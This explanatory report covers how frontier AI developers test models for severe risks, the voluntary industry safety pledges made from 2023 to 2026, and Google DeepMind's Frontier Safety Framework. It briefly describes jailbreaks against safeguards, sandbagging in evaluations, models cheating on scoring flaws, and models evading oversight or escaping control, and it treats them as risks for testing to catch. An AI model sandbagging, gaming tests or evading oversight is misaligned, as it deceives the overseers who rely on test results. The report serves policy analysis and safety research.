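# Safety testing by frontier AI developers: what they have promised, how they test, and what role industry should have

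## What is a safety test of a frontier AI model?

A safety test of a frontier AI model is a planned attempt to find out whether the model could contribute to serious harm. Testers may measure what the model can do, observe what it tends to do, or try to get past the protections around it. Models acquire their abilities through training on very large amounts of data, rather than from engineers programming each one. Even the developer often cannot predict which abilities will appear, so someone has to test for them afterwards.

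A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time, so a model can leave the category when better ones appear. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" in much the same way, to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI.

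California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, a general-purpose model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model). The act also has a class of "large" frontier developers, which BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

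SB 53 also sets numerical thresholds for severe harm. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another law firm's guide, the act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Possible causes include a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm the model did not materially contribute to. Testers have to make the same distinction, because a model that repeats textbook material may give users nothing they couldn't find in a library.

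### Five kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In one common format, taken from cybersecurity training, testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", inside a target computer system, give the model software tools, and see whether it can break in and find the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses this format heavily because a computer can score the result and testers can vary the difficulty. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) also describes sets of open-ended questions. A second AI model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts, and human markers check the marking. These automated tests are cheap and cover a wide range of capabilities, but they do not closely resemble real use, and UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

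In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the model behave harmfully. UK AISI's experts sometimes work through the known steps of a particular crime and record where the model helps. At other times they start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. Red-teamers can follow up on unexpected findings, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. However, red teaming costs more than a fixed list, covers less, and usually tries each scenario only once. Bengio and colleagues add that the outcome depends on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds, and the tools the model can use. A team may find nothing because it lacked time or access.

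An uplift study measures how much a model helps people perform a task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a biology example in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. One group of volunteers has a frontier model, a control group has only web search, and both attempt specific steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups indicates how much risk the model adds. This method assesses that risk more directly than testing the model's answers does, but it is slow, and the tasks have to be harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones. No institute can run such a study for every danger. UK AISI uses its human studies partly to learn what level of ability should cause concern, and then watches for that level with cheaper automated tests.

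Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. A safeguard test is an attempt to get past them. Testers may look for a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that defeats all the safeguards at once. They may also focus on one field, for example by checking whether the safeguards stop the model from giving out information useful for creating a new pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating safeguard tests whenever the developer changes the training data or the safeguards, fine-tunes the model again, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger product.

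An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave. Bengio and colleagues call these tendencies propensities, distinguish them from capabilities, and define alignment as the propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. For example, testers might set a programming task and leave a flaw in the program that scores it, to see whether a capable model does the work or exploits the flaw. Frontier models have cheated in real evaluations, according to findings UK AISI published in July 2026 about its own tests.

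The labels overlap. A red team may probe a model's abilities or its safeguards, so "we red-teamed the model" does not specify what the team measured. Different kinds of results also do not add up to a single danger score. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separately scores a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to attack and the harmfulness of its answers. Knowledge alone can overstate the risk, because a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them. A model may also refuse most requests but give usable instructions when it does answer, so refusals alone can understate the risk. The harmfulness score covers only the requests that the model answers, so it is incomplete without the other two.

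### Elicitation, and why weak tests reassure

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a problem into parts, give it access to a command line or the internet, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They can also build a "scaffold", software that feeds the model's results back to it so that it can plan and correct itself, or fine-tune the model on the kind of task being tested.

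Passing a test proves that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have prompted it poorly, withheld a tool that a criminal would have, or stopped too early. These errors all lower the score, and a low score permits a release without extra protection. Refusals also lower the score, because a model that declines a question about pathogens scores the same as one that does not know the answer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends measuring maximum capability before the developer adds safeguards, and outside testers may have to break the safeguards before they can measure it. Bengio and colleagues also describe "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its ability in a test, possibly to avoid restrictions.

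AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. One elicitation choice is how long to let the model work. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, describes tests at different budgets of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in its set of narrow cyber problems only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

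Longer tasks take more tokens, so a tight token budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. UK AISI concludes that a score still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on the model's ability. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work, as it can with code.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. The standard remedy is to use separate tasks for tuning and scoring. How much effort testers should put into elicitation depends on whom they are worried about, since a lone amateur cannot do what a well-funded state laboratory can. Readers therefore need to know the set-up as well as the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, describes a capability claim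 without its elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### One risk, from scenario to release

In one threat scenario, a person with no laboratory training wants to make and release a dangerous pathogen and has access to a chatbot. Specialists work out what currently stops such a person, who might be unable to find a workable method or to tell why an experiment failed. They then ask which of these obstacles a model could remove. UK AISI calls this risk modelling and says it is needed to turn test results into statements about risk.

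Developers use the scenario to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. (Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.) They usually attach an if-then commitment to the threshold. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully assist novices in creating and deploying CBRN weapons, the developer introduces enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. A frontier safety framework is the published policy that contains such commitments.

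"Meaningfully" is hard to test, so somebody has to decide, preferably beforehand, which scores would count as crossing the line. UK AISI says it aims to do this for each threshold. The tests must also fit the scenario. If the worry is what a novice could do with the model, the prompts should sound like a novice's, and testers can take them from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems. UK AISI's plan starts with automated questions, which take a few days to run. If the score is worrying, experts probe the model for one or two weeks. A large jump in ability leads to full red teaming and possibly an uplift study, which can take several more weeks.

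Often the result is neither clearly below the threshold nor clearly above it. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it to be above the threshold. They applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. That is a sensible way to handle an unclear result, but an announcement of stronger safeguards therefore does not prove that a model is dangerous.

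For the pathogen scenario, safeguards might include training the model to refuse, filters on questions and answers, and checks on who holds an account. The developer also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters. These safeguards then need testing too. Finally, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may release the model to everyone, offer it first to a small group, or hold it back. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate that judgement before release.

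### Safety cases and system cards

A developer can set out its reasoning for a release in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the pathogen scenario, the developer could argue that the model lacks the ability to help a novice, citing capability evaluations and an uplift study. Or it could concede that the model has the ability and argue that the safeguards keep novices from reaching it, relying mainly on tests of those safeguards. Either argument fails if one of its steps fails, for instance if the elicitation was poor. A safety case also covers only its stated use, so one written for a chatbot behind the company's own filters does not apply to a version that anyone can download.

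A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results at release, usually with some account of the training and the known limitations. Unlike a safety case, it does not have to connect those results to a conclusion, so it can list forty scores without showing which of them decided the release. Developers first published system cards voluntarily. SB 53 now requires certain developers to post a report on their website before they make a new frontier model available, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

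### Who tests, and when

The developer runs most tests. It has the model first and knows how it was made, but it also has a product to sell. Government institutes have no product to sell, and they can use secret information about hostile groups that no company holds. The main ones discussed below are UK AISI and CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. In July 2026 the two published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of a model named Kimi K3. Independent evaluators, organisations that belong to neither the developer nor the government, can check a company's claims and may find weaknesses that its own staff missed. Some of them, called embedded evaluators, work inside a developer with continuing access. Even an independent test does not guarantee that a model is safe, and UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for outside evaluations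 to certify a system as safe.

Testing can begin while a model is still in training. Quick general benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, show whether it has passed the previous best. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) discusses such leading indicators as an early warning of new abilities. The next time to test is before staff start using the model inside the company. This stage is easy to overlook because the public does not see it, but leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. A model's weights can be stolen, or the model can behave harmfully, before it is launched.

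System cards mostly describe pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model is released to the public. Developers evaluate the model's capabilities after it has learned to follow instructions but before they add safeguards, then test the safeguards once they are in place.

Testing continues after release because an update or a new tool such as web search can change what the model can do. People outside the company can also change this by discovering a new jailbreak or publishing better software for running models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. AISI adds that as the cost per token falls, more people can afford to use abilities that were once too expensive to draw out of a model.

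## What have developers promised to test?

Before any law required it, frontier developers promised governments that they would test their models. Since July 2023 they have joined five main pledges, all voluntary, that deal with testing for severe risks. Only the 2024 Seoul pledge obliges a company to hold back a model that fails a test, and none of the five penalizes a company that breaks its promise, for example by not testing properly.

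### The White House commitments, July 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden administration that both their own staff and outsiders would red-team their models. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) joined that September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* described many of their commitments as similar to the earlier ones.

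The companies did not say how much red-teaming would be enough or name a level of danger at which they would stop. A company could hire a few contractors for a week and truthfully report that it had done external red-teaming.

### The dispute over Bletchley, November 2023

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. People have argued ever since about whether the companies promised to let governments test models before release.

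The main document is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement in which the UK, as host, recorded the outcome of the discussion. It lists participants but has no signatures. The participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing. They "acknowledged" that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests, that governments have an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", and that these tests should take place both before and after deployment. In the statement, no company undertakes to hand over a model. Governments planned to share test results with other countries where the model would be in use, if they could do so safely. The participants did not discuss what should happen to a model that did badly.

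The statement also ties each government's role to models developed in its own country. On that wording, the UK could expect to handle the testing of models that Google DeepMind built in London, while models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would fall mainly to the United States. Other governments keep the right to protect their citizens once a model is in use in their countries, but the statement does not give them access to the model beforehand.

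The UK government used stronger words when it addressed the public. Its web page introducing the statement, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), says the participants "agreed to collaborate on testing". Its press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, opens by saying that governments and companies had agreed a plan. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced there a "historic agreement" to work together on testing models before and after release, and said that companies should not be left to assess their own work. Further down, though, the press release says only that governments and companies "recognised" that both have a crucial role.

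Journalists mostly reported the stronger version of the promise. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) puts it in the headline but calls the agreement non-binding. The following May, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) stated as fact that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before deployment. It also cited a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given UK AISI that access.

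There is some evidence for an unwritten promise. The UK set its new institute the goal of being ready to assess the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024, and the institute could hardly assess them before release unless companies supplied them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both appear in the press release, and neither contradicted Sunak, but neither offered access. Hassabis called for governments, industry and civil society to develop tests together, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with the institute. Their silence is weak evidence, because executives rarely correct the host when they supply a friendly quotation for a launch.

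Neither document specifies which models a company would share, how long before release, or how much access it would give. Perhaps some executives gave informal assurances that ministers then described as an agreement. A company that withheld a model from UK AISI in early 2024 broke no published promise, although it may have gone against what ministers had good reason to expect. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned in the same press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

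### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

Six months later the companies put commitments in writing. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government described having signatories from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe as a world first. Others had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

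AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, hosts the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the preamble, the companies again commit to red-teaming their models internally and externally, now for "severe and novel threats", and to reporting publicly what the models can do. They also promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, due in France. Most of the eight numbered paragraphs that follow concern what the framework should contain or how the company should apply it.

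**Assessment before deployment.** Under paragraph I, companies promise to assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Only the assessment before deployment is unconditional. The paragraph doesn't require any particular test, so a company might argue, for example, that a new model differs too little from the last one to need the full set of tests. The assessment should consider the model's abilities, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

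Companies should also consider outside test results "as appropriate", including those from independent evaluators and from their home governments, meaning the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. For Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the US government, and results from UK AISI are covered only if the US government deems the institute an appropriate body. The commitment does not require companies to give outsiders the access needed to produce such results.

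**Thresholds.** In paragraph II the companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". They must explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and monitor how close a model is to crossing them. Home governments and other trusted actors should contribute to setting the thresholds, again "as appropriate". A company can define a threshold by what the model can do, by an estimate of the risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model.

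A footnote adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A threshold of "unacceptable biological risk" would not meet that standard, but one set at a particular result in an uplift study would come much closer. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies could choose very different ones and both keep the promise.

**The promise to stop.** Paragraphs III and IV cover what a company does when a model reaches a threshold. If tests show that a model would meaningfully help the novice in the pathogen scenario, the company can add safeguards. It may then continue if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The last sentence of paragraph IV, under which companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", applies only if no safeguards can reduce the risk enough.

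This is the strongest promise in any of the five pledges. It applies to development as well as deployment, so cancelling a launch while continuing to build the model would not satisfy it. Its main weakness is that the companies themselves decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since they may proceed "only if they assess" that it is. They also reserved the right to change their approach if they publish the change and the reasons. A company facing an awkward result could therefore loosen its threshold, explain why, and arguably still comply. The pledge also doesn't cover unclear results, which are common.

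**Who may see the results.** Under paragraph VII, companies tell the public how they are carrying out their commitments. They may leave out information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, as appropriate. This leaves the company to decide how much its government sees, and when. Belfield (2025) takes up that question in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*

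Paragraph VIII requires each company to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing its models' risks, judging whether its framework is adequate, and checking that it follows the framework. A company that consults nobody can therefore comply by saying so. This is still one of the easier duties to check, because the explanation is either there or missing, and any outsiders the company names can confirm or deny their part.

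No inspector checks whether developers keep these promises, and they face no penalty for breaking them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether the companies had kept them.

### The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025 and 2026

The Seoul frameworks were due by the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, but the summit itself added little on testing. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, Canada, 2025) lists the participants' six priorities, which range from wider access to AI to its effect on jobs and the environment. One priority is that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, among other qualities, but none of the six calls for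 companies to test their models.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, frontier developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first was to produce evidence on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The second covered "multilingual and contextual evaluations", or tests across languages and local settings, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

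Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presented the two commitments as being about safety, which seems generous. Multilingual tests can matter for safety, since a safeguard that works in English may not work in Hindi, but a company can run them without looking for severe risks. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a wider shift at the summit from safety as the main theme towards adoption and development.

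### The White House Accord, September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which returned attention to severe risks. The same day, Trump ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

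The accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, has four layers. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

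In the third layer, an auditor assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. This is a narrower task than independently testing the model. An auditor could truthfully report that every control works as designed without measuring what the model can do or assessing whether the design is good enough. The companies also did not choose a common method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor, although the companies will meet regularly to agree standards.

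The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the four layers do not require the company to show them to the public or to a government. The company must remedy anything that goes wrong, but the accord sets no threshold and does not require the company to delay a release in the meantime. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all gone further at Seoul. The accord is more specific than the Seoul commitments about who does the checking, because each company must now assign that job to named groups of people. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

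### The Paris call, November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France brought together political leaders, company heads and researchers, in person and by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the leaders of the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US treasury secretary. But none of those four countries is on the list of first signatories, which Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, citing the Canadian prime minister's office.

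That list has the leaders of six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also has ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. BetaKit reported that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed when France announced the call. xAI is not on the list either. The call remains open to new signatories.

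*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. According to ABC Color, which gives the fullest account of the duties, developers promise to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models. Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluation, with special attention to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control over AI systems. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository.

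Such a repository would let outsiders compare models from different companies, which the accord does not help them do. Its usefulness will depend on who decides which results are sensitive. The promise to help independent experts also goes beyond paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, under which a company only has to explain whether outsiders took part.

The call is less definite about what happens after a failure. Developers promise to have mechanisms for shutting down their models, but that promise does not establish when a company must use them. Governments promise secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that a company skipped a test or hid its results. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement specified neither a timetable nor sanctions.

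Critics concentrated on enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacks teeth. In *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against anything in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. He is right that nobody can compel a signatory to comply. A voluntary text can still have some effect because outsiders can judge a company against it, and legislators have since drawn on the frameworks that companies promised at Seoul.

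### Which promises can an outsider check?

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that took part in all five pledges, and Google took part in all but the Paris call. The public can learn more from a company's participation if people without special access could find out that it had broken a promise. That is easiest for promises to publish a document or appoint someone, and hardest for promises about how a company will judge its own results, such as the Seoul promise to stop.

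| Pledge | What companies promised | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Internal and external red-teaming | Partly. A company can show that it happened, but there is no standard for how much is enough. |
| Bletchley, 2023 | To collaborate with governments on testing | No. The statement contains no specific company duty. |
| Seoul, 2024 | To publish a safety framework before the summit in France | Yes. There is a deadline and a public document. |
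| Seoul, 2024 | To set thresholds for intolerable risk | Partly. Anyone can read the thresholds, but seeing whether a model has crossed one usually takes the company's own test results. |
| Seoul, 2024 | To assess risks before deployment | Partly. A published report shows that an assessment took place, but not that it was thorough. |
| Seoul, 2024 | Not to develop or deploy a model if risk stays above the threshold | Rarely. The company judges the remaining risk and can revise the threshold. |
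| Seoul, 2024 | To explain how outsiders were involved, if at all | Yes. The explanation is public, and the outsiders can confirm it. |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Multilingual and contextual evaluations | Not for severe risks, which the promise does not mention. |
| White House Accord, 2026 | An outside auditor and an independent board committee | Partly. A company can name both, but it need not publish what they find. |
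| Paris call, 2026 | To help independent experts evaluate models | Partly. Experts can say whether they got access, but "qualified" is open to interpretation. |
| Paris call, 2026 | To publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository | Yes, once the repository exists. It has no announced date. |

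## How does Google DeepMind test its models?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, builds the Gemini models and tests them for severe risks under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework lists the abilities that worry the company and the steps staff must take before releasing a model that has one. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, contains no test questions or scores. According to its frontier safety web page, the company publishes results in safety reports on individual models and summarises them in model cards.

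### The research behind the framework

Google DeepMind's researchers worked out much of this approach before the company had a framework. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that a developer should find out whether a model has abilities that could cause extreme harm and whether it would be inclined to use them. They wanted developers to use the answers when deciding whether to keep training a model, whether to release it, and how closely to guard it.

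Laura Weidinger and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), argued that testers should examine what happens when people use a model and how it affects society, as well as the model itself. If a model makes up medical advice, for example, testers could measure how often its answers are wrong, whether patients believe them, and whether public health suffers. The Frontier Safety Framework deals mostly with the model's own abilities. Harmful manipulation is an exception, because without evidence about people, testers can hardly tell whether a model changes their minds.

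In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues tried out tests on the first generation of Gemini models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (whether a model could obtain resources and keep copies of itself running) and self-reasoning (whether it could reason about itself and change its own set-up). The researchers found no strong dangerous abilities but flagged early warning signs. The company published version 1.0 of the framework two months later.

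The cyber tests became more systematic in 2025. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real cases of AI involvement in cyber incidents to identify seven typical kinds of attack. They then looked for the stages that require the most time, skill or money. A model that makes a difficult stage easy could enable many more people to carry out an attack, while one that speeds up an already easy stage may change little.

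Phuong and colleagues also published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* in 2025. Its tests show whether a model can get around oversight and whether it understands the setting it runs in. None of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

For harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind studied how a model influences people as well as whether it succeeds. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) separated persuasion by reasons and evidence from manipulation, which exploits people's biases and weaknesses. When the company added a level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, Flynn, King and Dragan wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it built on the company's research into such mechanisms.

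### The capability levels

Version 3.1 covers four domains. Three are risks of misuse by people: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The fourth combines machine learning research and development (ML R&D) with misalignment, and covers models that speed up AI research or escape human control.

To set a Critical Capability Level (CCL), staff trace the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Since April 2026 the framework has also included Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower and mark a risk of harm that is "significant but not severe".

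| Domain | Level | A model reaches the level if, without safeguards, it… | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | CBRN uplift TCL | helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | None specified |
| CBRN | CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber | Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
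| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | Level 2+ |
| ML R&D and misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness TCL | understands its situation and evades basic oversight so well that staff cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | None specified |
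| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | has sped up AI development so much that progress is substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
| ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | Level 4 |

The security levels come from RAND, a research institute, and describe how well a company protects its model weights. Higher levels mean protection against more capable thieves. Google DeepMind added "Level 2+", which includes extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

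The CBRN and cyber definitions depend on the word "severe", which the framework's glossary does not define. A critic could therefore know how well a Gemini model hacks and still be unable to show that it had reached the threshold. California's SB 53, by comparison, defines harm in terms of deaths, serious injuries and dollars. Google DeepMind has a reason to avoid a precise number, since nobody can reliably convert a test score into expected casualties. But the Seoul commitments call for thresholds that people can check, and these definitions leave most of the checking to the company's judgement.

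The level for ML R&D acceleration has a different weakness. A model reaches it only after people have used the model to speed up AI progress, so before then staff can only watch for signs that the model is close.

### From early warnings to a safety case

Google DeepMind runs a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. The assessment checks how close the model is to each level, mainly through early-warning evaluations, which are tests built around the specific threat scenarios in each domain. Testers try to give the model suitable software and enough computing power, because people outside the company may work harder to draw out an ability than the testers did.

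Google DeepMind makes an exception for ML R&D, where it may also use evidence of how much AI has sped up its own work, because it does not expect anyone else to work much harder at automating AI research than it does. This is a sensible source of evidence, but outsiders cannot see it.

For each CCL, staff also set an alert threshold slightly below it. For example, if they believe a model that can solve nearly all of a set of hard hacking problems would reach the CCL, they might set the alert at half the problems. This gives them time to prepare safeguards before a better version arrives. The threshold can also draw on expert opinion, so it doesn't have to be a single score.

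When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff analyse the risk, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan, which usually involves stronger safeguards. If they conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, they may move the alert threshold instead. This can be reasonable, because a threshold that harmless models cross is a poor warning of danger. However, the same staff who respond to a crossed threshold can also move it, and the framework does not require them to publish the old and new values.

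Staff give an updated model a lighter check and repeat the full assessment only if its abilities are meaningfully greater and they believe the increase could undermine their reasons for considering the model acceptable. An update with better hacking skills could therefore be released without a full assessment if staff judged that those reasons still held.

A model that reaches a CCL needs a safety case. For misuse, staff must complete it before an external release. For the two ML R&D levels, they must also complete it before "high-risk" internal uses, such as building Google's security infrastructure or automating AI research. When Flynn and colleagues extended these reviews to large internal deployments, they explained that a model of this kind could act in undirected ways while helping to develop other AI systems, and so could do harm even if it were never released.

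Models at a TCL need an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case. If a model reaches the stealth level, staff repeat the assessment periodically and also cover the model's use inside the company. The framework has no similar requirement for internal use of models that reach the misuse levels, because Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address the risk of misuse by its own employees.

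When Google DeepMind assesses the risk of misuse, it may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another company already offers a public model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. A criminal who can use the rival's model does gain little from a second one, but if other developers reason the same way, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of this problem when it writes that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

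The framework also sets looser rules for developing models than for releasing them. Staff may continue developing a model that has reached a CCL if the security around its weights is adequate, and they may judge that security adequate because other companies protect similar models no better. Version 3.1 has no rule that plainly matches Google's Seoul promise to stop development as well as deployment.

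### Who decides

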